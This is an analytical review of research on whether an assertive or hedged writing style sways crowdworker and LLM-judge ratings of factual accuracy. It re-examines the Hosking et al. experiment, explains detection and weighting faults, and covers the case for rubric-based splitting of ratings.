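# How assertive style affects ratings of factual accuracy in AI model outputs

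## How raters judge factual accuracy, and where style can enter

Companies that build AI language models grade the models' answers, both to compare models and to train them. Paid people do some of the grading and other AI models do the rest. Graders judge, among other things, whether an answer is true. For example, hair and fingernails do not keep growing after death. Suppose one model writes that it is an indisputable fact that they do, and another writes that they do but that it is not sure. A grader reads one of the two answers and is asked only whether it contains a factual error. Ideally, the answer's tone would not affect the grader's reply. The example comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often AI graders pick a false answer that sounds certain over a true one that sounds doubtful.

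### Raters, ratings and rewards

A rater is whoever grades a model's output. Raters may be crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, experts such as doctors or programmers, or LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to grade model outputs. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than four million US dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, and hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Employers have fired several contractors for letting AI do the work, so some supposedly human ratings probably come from a language model.

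A holistic rating is one overall score or preference for a whole answer, such as four out of five. A criterion-level rating is a separate score or yes/no verdict on one quality, such as factuality. A rubric is the written list of criteria. Splitting, or decomposition, means replacing one holistic rating with several criterion-level ratings, which the developer may then recombine. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow a finer division from education. An analytic rubric scores each dimension on a scale, while an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a proposition that the answer either satisfies or doesn't, as in the question about hair and nails.

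In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether a response was factually incorrect, regardless of what the request said. This was one of the harder questions in the study. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer, but only 0.64 on factuality. A refusal is visible in the response, but to find a factual error a rater has to know the truth already or look it up, which is slow. Hosking and colleagues point out that annotators look for shortcuts, and so tend to judge by surface properties rather than by those that take effort to check. This is the most obvious way for style to affect factuality ratings.

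What happens to the ratings afterwards depends on their purpose. A benchmark usually reports the fraction of answers that the rater marks as correct. In training, the ratings become a reward, the score that the training procedure pushes a model to increase. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement with rubrics. Each prompt comes with its own criteria and a weight for each one. An LLM judge then gives every criterion a 1 if the answer satisfies it and a 0 if it doesn't, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number. The default formula, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), is a sum or an average, weighted where the task says which criteria matter more:

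$R = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$

Here $g_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If "contains no factual error" has weight 5 in a rubric whose weights total 10, an answer with one reported error loses half of the available reward.

People and models often share this job. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote the criteria and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes/no criteria per prompt. The LLM judge cost about $12 for the whole run, which helps explain why developers leave the verdicts to a model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics under five different judges, and the results varied substantially when only the judge changed.

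### What counts as style

Assertiveness is how confidently a text presents its claims, whether or not they are true. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "I am not sure". Linguistic complexity is the use of long words, technical terms and difficult sentences. These properties can be measured, at least roughly. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, in simple words or like an expert, and then had people score the answers' assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5. The scores moved as intended, but raters also tended to find simply worded answers less assertive. Assertiveness may itself have more than one component. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, examined the internal activations of Llama models that they had trained on human annotations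 of assertiveness, and found separate emotional and logical components.

Style contamination is how much a criterion-level rating changes with style when the quality being judged stays the same. Suppose raters report an error in 60% of a set of false answers when the answers are hedged, and in 45% when the same answers sound certain. The contamination of the factuality rating is then 15 percentage points. If the criterion were instead whether the answer expresses suitable caution, a change in the rating would not be contamination, because tone is what raters would be judging.

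The direct way to measure how much style distorts accuracy ratings is to compare ratings of an answer with ratings of a content-preserving rewrite, which makes the same claims in a different tone. Such rewrites are hard to produce because some hedges change the claim. "Hair may grow after death" is a weaker claim than "hair grows after death", so a rater who judges it more leniently isn't obviously making a mistake. "I am not sure, but hair grows after death" keeps the unhedged claim and adds that the speaker is unsure.

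Yin and colleagues used a language model to produce such rewrites for 500 pairs of answers, making the false answer in each pair assertive and the true one tentative. They checked 50 of the altered examples by hand and confirmed that the facts had not changed. Three recent LLM judges still chose the true answer in 92 to 99% of pairs, so a confident tone rarely misled them, at least on short factual questions. But each judge could compare the true answer with the false one, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer contains an error. The judges' errors also don't isolate the effect of style, since they include any mistakes the judges would have made on plainly worded pairs.

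The remaining influence measures how much of style's effect is left after a rating is split into separate criteria. It is the effect of style on the combined criterion scores divided by its effect on a holistic score. If an assertive rewrite raises the holistic score by 0.5 points and the combined score, on the same scale, by 0.2, the remaining influence is 0.4. A value of 0 would mean that splitting removed the effect of style, and 1 that it removed none of it.

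### Weighting faults and detection faults

Suppose a rater gives the confident answer about hair and nails four out of five. The rater may have noticed that the claim is false but deducted only one point because the answer was otherwise clear and helpful. This is a weighting fault, in which the rater counts a known error too little in the overall score. Or the rater may have believed the claim and deducted the point for something else. This is a detection fault, in which the rater misses the error. The score is four in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a holistic rating which fault occurred.

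A rater can identify an error and still give it too little weight in the score. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges mark 224 real solutions from school mathematics exams against a step-by-step scheme. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 64 of them. The largest group of these disagreements, 26 cases, was about how severe an error was, and the model often gave partial credit that the scheme didn't allow. In one case, it identified the student's key error in its written reasoning but still gave too high a mark.

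An example of a detection fault comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which tested whether LLM judges would notice that an answer relied on an outdated document. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and its replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from an official-looking record, which had gaps and so listed some outdated documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors from the texts alone, but only 1 when the faulty line was added. Across all four judges, most of the missed answers passed without any finding. Neither this experiment nor the one on exam solutions is about tone, but this one shows that an extra cue can stop an LLM judge from reporting an error it would otherwise report. A confident tone might be a cue of that kind.

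Splitting addresses the weighting fault directly. Once the rater answers yes to the question about factual errors, the formula deducts the amount the rubric's designer chose, regardless of how serious the rater thinks the errors are. The weights can still be distorted when an LLM judge gives graded scores instead of plain verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that the gap between a judge's scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria can be wider for some criteria than for others, so criteria assigned equal weights affect the total unequally. A designer can see this problem and adjust for it.

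If factuality has weight $w$ and the rater reports a fraction $d$ of real errors, each error lowers an answer's score by $w \times d$ on average. Splitting lets the designer choose $w$, but it may not fix the detection fault. A direct question about errors might raise $d$ by prompting the rater to check, or $d$ could stay the same, and stay lower for confident answers than for hedged ones. Whether splitting is a remedy for style depends mainly on which of these happens.

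### Why reported errors need a reference

It would be convenient to settle the matter by counting. Give raters some assertive answers and some hedged ones, and see where they report more errors. The trouble is that the reported error rate mixes several things. Write $e$ for the share of answers that really contain an error, $d$ for the share of those that the rater reports, and $f$ for the share of error-free answers in which the rater reports an error anyway. The reported rate is then

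$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same relation in terms of correct answers. Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so $d$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.1. When half of the answers are wrong, this judge marks 40% of all answers wrong, and when a tenth are wrong, it marks 16%. The judge's raw error rate matches the true one only when the true rate is 25%.

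A style can change $e$ as well as $d$. If a developer tells a model to sound authoritative, the model may well make more claims, and different ones. The invented numbers below show how badly this can mislead.

| Answers | Really contain an error | Errors the rater reports | False alarms | Reported error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 25% | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Assertive | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |

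The assertive answers are less accurate but appear more accurate. Suppose instead that the rater caught 70% of errors in both styles. A reported rate of 22% would then mean that only 20% of the assertive answers contained an error, and that they really were more accurate. The last column is consistent with both explanations, and we can tell which is correct only with a better estimate of the true error rate from another source. For this reason, Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, labelled 300 outputs themselves for each error type.

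Lee and colleagues correct for rater error by estimating $d$ and $f$ on a set of answers that people have also labelled, then solving for the true rate, $e = (r - f)/(d - f)$. This works if the rater's error rates are the same for everything being compared, which they aren't if style changes detection. Applying the hedged answers' values of $d$ and $f$ to the assertive row of the table gives a corrected rate of 20% when the true rate is 30%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data when comparing two models rather than two styles. On biology questions, one judge's value of $d - f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, little better than guessing, for the other's. Using the same correction for both models in that subject could confidently rank the better model below the worse one. Avoiding this problem when comparing styles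 requires estimating detection separately for each style, using labelled answers in each.

Studies need to measure false alarms as well as caught errors, because a hedge could raise the catch rate either by helping raters find errors or by making them suspicious of everything. Shah and colleagues addressed this by pairing each faulty answer with a version in which the question was dated earlier, when the cited document was still in force and the answer was correct. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the question's date, so it would have looked like an excellent checker if tested only on the faulty answers.

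Human reference labels are only estimates of the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that if they contain mistakes, comparing a judge with them measures agreement with the human labeller rather than correctness. Researchers can correct for known human error rates, but only if they assume that the judge and the labeller err independently given the true answer. This assumption is demanding in research on style, because a confident tone could mislead both crowdworkers and the experts who check them. Both would then miss the same errors, and the effect of style would look smaller than it is.

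Lists of accepted answers can leave out correct ones. In development tests for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against such lists wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. The paper concludes that a grader must above all avoid errors that consistently favor one side. If grading mistakes vary with tone, they can create a false difference between assertive and hedged answers or hide a real one, whereas scattered mistakes make the comparison less precise.

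Advocates of splitting the overall rating into separate ones argue that factual accuracy needs its own weight, so that polish can't make up for errors. Critics reply that style affects each separate rating much as it affected the overall one, so splitting moves this influence without removing it. Others defend raters who are swayed by confident wording, since it may be partly evidence of truth. Still others think the number of questions matters less than whether raters check the claims against outside evidence.

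## The experiment that found fewer reported errors in assertive answers

The claim that people report fewer errors in confident answers rests mainly on one 2023 paper, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Cohere. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2024. The researchers ran two experiments. The first examined which kinds of error lower an answer's overall score. The second changed the tone of the answers and compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found themselves.

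### How the experiment worked

Each prompt asked for a summary of a news article, a product description based on an Amazon specification, or practical instructions on a topic from the how-to site WikiHow. Five models answered the prompts: Command 6B and Command 52B from Cohere, Falcon 40B Instruct, MPT 30B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat. These models were available in 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so the error rates below don't show how often today's models are wrong.

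Hosking and colleagues changed the style by adding an instruction to the model's input. For low assertiveness, they told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. For high assertiveness, they told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. In two other conditions, they asked for short, simple words, as if for a child, or for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. The baseline condition had no style instruction. Raters saw the request and the answers but never the instruction. The models produced 1,500 answers, or 300 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly.

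Three separate groups of crowdworkers, recruited through Prolific, rated the answers. One group looked for errors, another gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and the third scored assertiveness and complexity. All were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, adds that they lived in the UK or the US and had completed at least 100 studies.

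The crowdworkers who rated errors saw two answers at a time and judged, yes or no, whether each contained each of seven types of error. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each criterion separately where possible. The instructions included an explanation that an irrelevant answer can still pass on factuality. Advocates of splitting recommend this approach.

The raters' pay suggests that they looked up few facts. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, so that rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time the rater had to read the request, which sometimes included a whole news article, read two answers and give 14 verdicts.

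For comparison, the authors labelled 300 of the answers themselves. They call these labels "expert", in quotation marks, and describe them as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates.

### What the crowdworkers and the authors reported

The main results exclude refusals. The table gives the rate of factual errors in the remaining answers. The gaps come from the paper and were calculated before rounding. The last column is the crowd's rate divided by the authors' rate.

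| Style instruction | Crowd | Authors | Gap in points | Crowd rate as a share of authors' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 | 21% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 | 9% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 | 20% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 | 24% |

The crowd reported an error rate more than two thirds lower for the assertive answers than for the cautious ones, while the rate the authors found was roughly twice as high. A developer who relied on the crowd would have concluded that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more accurate, even though the assertive answers were less accurate by the authors' labels.

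The ratings for inconsistency, where an answer misrepresents something in the request, follow the same pattern. The crowd reported it in 8.5% of cautious answers, 5.0% of baseline answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors found it in 14.6%, 15.2% and 19.3%. A rater can find an inconsistency by rereading the request, so the pattern isn't confined to facts that take a web search to check. The authors' rate was also almost the same for cautious and baseline answers, so a difference in real errors can't easily explain why the crowd reported fewer in the baseline ones.

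The finding on complexity is much weaker. The crowd's factuality reports didn't vary significantly with instructed complexity, and the authors found fewer errors in the complex answers. Raters reported a slightly larger share of the errors in complex answers, when they should have reported a smaller share if technical language had made them miss errors. Hosking concluded that assertiveness biases raters and that complexity doesn't seem to.

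### How much of the gap comes from tone

Hosking and colleagues base their conclusion on the gap between the crowd's error rate and the authors', which widens as answers become more assertive. But the gap also grows whenever there are more errors to miss. If the crowd's rate had been 21% of the authors' rate in every condition, as it was at baseline, the gap would have been about 9.9 points for cautious answers and 19.4 for assertive ones. The different true error rates alone would then produce a difference of 9.5 points, more than half of the actual 16.9, without any effect of tone on the raters. The 9.5 figure depends on the assumed share, and would be 5.2 points at a constant 57% and 11.0 at a constant 9%.

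For repetition, the crowd reported about a fifth of the authors' rate in both simple answers (0.3% against 1.7%) and complex ones (3.2% against 15.2%). The gap between the two rates was larger for complex answers, at 12.1 points against 1.3, because those answers contained more repetition. The gap alone can therefore mislead by suggesting a large effect of complexity.

Crowdworkers reported factual errors in more of the cautious answers than the assertive ones, which is better evidence that tone matters. If they had reported a constant 21% share of the errors in both styles, they would have reported errors in 2.6% of the cautious answers and 5.2% of the assertive ones. They actually reported errors in 7.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

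These shares are ratios of rates, not the fraction of actual errors that the crowd caught. The crowd and the authors may have marked different answers, and the crowd's reported rate $r$ also includes false alarms. If we take the authors' rate as the true rate $e$, then $r/e$ equals the detection rate $d$ only when the false alarm rate $f$ is zero. Any false alarms make $d$ lower than $r/e$, so 57%, 21% and 9% are upper limits on detection.

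Detection may not have changed at all. If the crowd caught 9% of the errors in every tone, false alarms on 7% of the error-free cautious answers, 3% of the baseline ones and none of the assertive ones would produce the reported rates. The factuality rating would still depend on style, so this would still be contamination, but training raters to spot more errors wouldn't necessarily fix it. The published rates can't separate the two explanations, but comparing the crowd's labels with the authors' labels answer by answer would.

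A statistical correction can't fix ratings this poor either. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to LLM judges back to a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen. The formula divides by $d - f$, where $d$ is the share of false answers that raters mark as wrong and $f$ is the share of true answers they mark as wrong, so it breaks down when $d$ is no higher than $f$. For the assertive answers, if $f$ were 1%, $d$ would be about 6% and $d - f$ about 5%. A change of one percentage point in the crowd's reported rate would then move the corrected estimate by about 20 points.

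The rule for combining raters' judgments also affects the results. In the first experiment, four crowdworkers judged each answer and the majority verdict counted, with a tie counting as half an error. The second experiment used a similar setup. When individual raters rarely detect errors, majority voting detects them even less often. If four raters worked independently and raised no false alarms, individual detection rates of about 55%, 30% and 18% would produce the shares of 57%, 21% and 9%. So tone may have changed a single rater's chance of noticing an error by a factor of three, compared with a factor of six in the voted figures.

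### How much data lies behind the percentages

The error rates in the paper are based on few answers. The paper gives percentages without counts, but only certain whole numbers fit those percentages. The counts below are reconstructed from them, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the reconstructed counts.

| Style instruction | Reconstructed count | Authors' error rate | Rough 95% interval |
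| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low assertiveness | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | 6% to 25% |
| None (baseline) | 12 of 59 | 20.3% | 12% to 32% |
| High assertiveness | 14 of 57 | 24.6% | 15% to 37% |
| Low complexity | 15 of 60 | 25.0% | 16% to 37% |
| High complexity | 11 of 59 | 18.6% | 11% to 30% |

The same group sizes also fit the reported rates for the other types of error. The sizes add up to 283, as expected if the authors labelled 60 answers per condition and then dropped 17 refusals, 12 of them from the low-assertiveness group.

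The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples of yes/no results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends them over the usual normal approximation, whose nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 questions. The intervals are still rough because the same models answered in every condition, so the answers aren't fully independent. The paper shows that data grouped in this way need further adjustment.

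With so few answers, the apparent doubling of true errors is uncertain. The assertive and cautious groups differ by 12 points, but the interval runs from about −3 to +26. The finding that complex answers contain fewer errors is weaker still, since it rests on 11 errors against 15 in groups of almost equal size. The interval for that difference runs from 21 points lower for complex answers to 9 points higher.

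The crowd rated more answers but reported few errors. If there were 300 answers per condition, minus refusals, the crowd reported roughly 16 errors among the cautious answers, 12 at baseline and 6 among the assertive ones. The drop from 16 to 6 is probably real, since an interval for the difference in rates runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points.

The crowd's share fell from 57% for cautious answers to 9% for assertive ones, a factor of about six. A rough interval for that factor, allowing for chance in all four rates, runs from just under 2 to just over 20. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although its size is very uncertain. The evidence is weaker for comparisons with the baseline. The share fell by a factor of 2.7 from cautious to baseline and 2.4 from baseline to assertive, but both intervals include no change.

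### What changed along with the tone

An answer written as if the model doesn't know the topic may well contain different claims. In one example from the paper, the user asks how to make sloe gin. Without a style instruction, Command 52B gives a recipe with quantities and steps. When it is told to be cautious, its answer states that it doesn't know much about sloe gin and explains how ordinary gin is made instead. A rater comparing these answers is therefore checking different claims. The cautious answer also doesn't answer the question, which might make a rater think worse of it in general.

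Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims, which they offer as the reason their own error count was lower for those answers. Length could also affect the crowdworkers, who in the first experiment reported more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones. Some of the extra errors they reported in cautious answers may therefore be due to the answers being shorter.

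Another problem is that the instructions changed tone unevenly. Hosking and colleagues found that the instruction to be cautious lowered the average assertiveness score from 3.58 to 2.83 out of 5, while the instruction to be authoritative raised it only to 3.73. Ordinary answers already sounded confident, so the experiment mostly compares cautious answers with two kinds of fairly confident ones. Yet the share of errors the crowd reported fell by a similar factor from cautious to ordinary answers and from ordinary to assertive ones, even though the first change in tone was five times larger. Chance or something other than perceived tone probably contributed to the low figure for assertive answers.

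The complex answers also suggest that perceived assertiveness isn't all that matters. Their average assertiveness score was 3.77, slightly above that of the answers written to be assertive, yet crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of them, twice the rate for assertive answers. That is a difference of about 13 reports to 6, which could also be due to chance.

Hosking and colleagues also grouped all the answers by their assertiveness score, regardless of the instruction used, and found that crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the more assertive ones. They take this as confirmation, but it is weak because the scoring question asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. An answer with an obvious mistake isn't very persuasive, so visible errors could have lowered the scores just as easily as a less assertive style could have made raters suspicious.

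Excluding refusals could also have distorted the comparison. Crowdworkers judged that models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% at baseline. If the models mostly refused requests they would have answered badly, the remaining cautious answers are better than a full set would have been. Including the refusals barely changes the results, with gaps of 5.0, 15.5 and 20.8 points in order of increasing assertiveness. But this doesn't correct for the selection, because a refusal contains few claims to get wrong. To avoid all these problems, an experiment would have to change the tone without changing the claims, as some other studies have tried to do.

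### Whether the authors' labels are good enough

Hosking and colleagues knew what they expected to find, and no procedure could have hidden an answer's tone from them. Hosking writes that they checked each output carefully because they had "a vested interest in the study". That is a reason to trust their diligence, but a vested interest could also lead someone to look harder for mistakes in assertive answers.

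That bias would have to be very large to produce the whole result. The crowd reported errors in 2.2% of assertive answers and 7.1% of cautious ones. If those reports reflected the truth, assertive answers would contain about 31% as many errors as cautious ones. If the 12.5% error rate for cautious answers is also correct, only about 2 of the 57 assertive answers would contain a factual error. The authors marked 14, so they would have had to mark about a dozen accurate answers as false.

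Hosking and colleagues probably missed errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists had to pass these to receive full pay. The researchers had planted an error in four fifths of the test claims. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, but their accuracy rose to 90.9% when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers over four rounds. Hosking and colleagues were probably more accurate than the unaided specialists, because recipes and product descriptions are much easier to verify than technical research claims. But the result shows that careful people with relevant knowledge can be poor at finding errors unaided.

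Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They also did their own labelling, looking for statements in news summaries that the source text didn't support. In one stage, they had a language model suggest as many possible errors as it could, then judged the suggestions themselves. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with the source.

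Missed errors would change the six-fold contrast only if the proportion missed varied with tone. If Hosking and colleagues overlooked a third of the errors in every condition, the true error rates would all be 50% higher and the crowd's shares would all be a third lower, but the contrast would remain. If assertive wording also led them to miss more errors, the true contrast is larger than the one they found. It is smaller only if they judged assertive answers more strictly than cautious ones.

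Rechecking the disputed answers would help more than using a larger crowd. Someone outside the project could follow the method of Huang and colleagues, reading the evidence on each side wherever the crowd and the authors disagreed and deciding which was right. There are only 283 labelled answers, so this wouldn't be a large job.

### When the answer belonged to another question

The first experiment provides separate evidence that crowdworkers don't judge each criterion independently. It used 900 outputs, from the same models except Llama 2, together with reference texts from the original datasets. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a request to summarize one article might appear with a summary of another. Raters correctly scored the mismatched answer below the one next to it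 more than 97% of the time.

Mismatched answers did badly on relevance, as they should. But pairing an answer with a different request doesn't change its factual accuracy, and raters had instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched answers. Their reports of repetition, refusal and bad formatting correctly stayed the same.

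The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence every verdict, so an answer that seems bad in one respect appears more likely to contain other kinds of errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It would also fit the results on assertiveness, because the cautious answers received the lowest overall scores, averaging 2.95 against 3.75 at baseline.

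With mismatched summaries, raters may have confused factuality with inconsistency rather than been swayed by a general impression of quality. A rater can quickly check an ordinary summary against the requested article on the screen. A summary of some other article contains names and events that aren't there, and a rater in a hurry may mark them as false because nothing supports them. In both cases, though, raters changed their answers about factual errors when the facts hadn't changed, even though they had been explicitly told to judge each criterion separately.

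Ratings of the human-written reference texts suggest that crowdworkers were also poor judges of unfamiliar details. They reported factual errors in 8.3% of these texts, more than for any of the four models, whose rates ranged from 4.2% to 6.9%. Professionals wrote the reference summaries. The reference texts weren't labeled for errors, so they may really have been worse, but it seems more likely that they contained true details that raters couldn't find in the request.

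### How little a reported factual error lowers the overall score

One group in the first experiment marked errors, and another gave the same outputs overall scores from 1 to 5 on whatever basis they liked. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. They used a Lasso regression, a version of linear regression that shrinks weights and sets the weakest ones to zero. Each weight is the expected loss in points when an output contains that type of error and everything else stays the same. Hosking and colleagues obtained these weights:

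| Type of error | Expected loss in overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency with the request | 0.21 |

The other four error types (harmful content, poor fluency, overstepping a chatbot's role and self-contradiction) got a weight of zero, and most of them hardly ever occurred. The weight for factual errors stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 when the researchers left out the other error types one at a time. A reported factual error therefore lowered an answer's rating by about a third of a point, less than repetition did.

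The regression can't establish that raters noticed factual errors and forgave them. The people who gave the overall scores could deduct points only for errors they noticed, and nobody asked them to look for any. The error labels came from other crowdworkers, who agreed much less about factuality than about refusals. When labels are unreliable, a regression usually underestimates the weight of whatever they measure. Refusals are obvious to both groups, so their weight of 0.95 is probably close to their true effect on the overall score. The weight of 0.35 for factual errors may reflect both real leniency and errors that one or both groups missed.

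Overall scores also rose with assertiveness. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive answers are better or whether good answers strike people as assertive. They saw early signs that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

After completing the checklist, the error raters also gave overall scores. For almost every type of error, their scores matched the reported errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. The researchers call this priming, meaning that being asked about particular errors made raters take more account of them. Part of the closer match may only reflect raters wanting their own two judgments to agree.

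## The case for splitting: factual accuracy gets its own weight

Hosking and colleagues found that a reported factual error lowered an answer's overall score less than repetition did. Few developers would choose those priorities, but when raters give only an overall score, each rater privately decides how much an error matters. Advocates of splitting want the developer to decide this instead and set the weight in a formula.

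### The argument for separate questions

A rater giving an overall score can go by how well an answer reads and never ask whether it is true. A separate question about factual errors makes the rater consider the truth at least once. A second person can also check a reply such as "this answer contains no factual error" by looking up the facts, which can't be done with an overall score of "four out of five". Chen and colleagues make the same argument for LLM judges in their survey of rubrics, describing explicit criteria as easier to interpret and harder to distort than a single score. One system they cover requires the judge to cite evidence for every scoring decision.

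The separate verdict on factual accuracy then gets its own weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that "factual correctness must outweigh secondary aspects such as stylistic clarity". With separate weights, good writing can earn only the points that the designer set aside for it.

### How LLM judges weighted style against correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how LLM judges weight different criteria when their instructions don't specify the weights. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and the model's score is its win rate. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justifying each comparison, and then gave an overall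 verdict. They also told the judge not to mix the criteria.

The four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. The table shows how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
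| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 means that style scores account for all but about 0.2% of the variation in overall scores, which leaves almost nothing for correctness to add. Yet the judges scored correctness and style differently for some models, or the two would correlate equally with the overall score. In those cases the overall score followed style. The fault is in the weighting, because the judge had already scored correctness just before its verdict but gave that score hardly any weight. A designer could have taken the same five scores and made correctness count for half.

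The correlation of 0.881 for correctness is less reassuring than it looks because it could have several causes. The tested models ranged from GPT models down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. Weak models write badly and also get facts wrong, so scores for almost any two qualities will rise together across such a range. The correctness criterion also covered whether the answer followed the user's instructions about style and formatting, in addition to whether its facts were right.

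The judge's impression of style may have influenced its correctness scores. Feuer and colleagues analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that correctness, completeness and style depended about equally on one underlying factor, which they called Quality. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style verdicts. A second factor affected correctness more than it affected the other criteria, so the judge did separate them to some extent. Still, the correctness score may partly reflect style, in which case giving it more weight would also give style more weight.

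In a second test, the researchers altered the highest-scoring model's answers and measured how much its score dropped. They changed one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o mini made the style changes, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, and also judged the answers.

| Change made to every answer | Share of score lost |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
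| Text cut as short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The false facts would lower a model's win rate from 40% to about 35%, and the sarcasm would lower it to under 2%. A score that penalizes rudeness seven times as heavily as false information is hard to defend. But the changes weren't of equal size. In the published example, the false version of a long answer about building a chatbot differs in one sentence, which recommends leaving data inconsistent instead of making it consistent. The sarcastic version has jeering remarks throughout. The judge's instructions also called for a friendly tone, so a rude answer broke an explicit rule.

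The 13% loss is weaker evidence of a weighting fault than the correlations are, because the judge may have missed the false sentence. We also can't infer much about assertiveness from sarcasm. Adding references to make answers look more authoritative cut the score by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

Advocates can also point to how poorly overall preferences track tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human-vote rankings on the Chatbot Arena website, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with reference answers. Further training on preference data raised one model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average score on knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

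### Marking errors where they occur

Splitting can go further than asking a separate question about the whole answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to highlight each error and label its type. One group of labels covered irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and another covered false or unverifiable claims. Workers also marked information that was missing from the answer as a whole.

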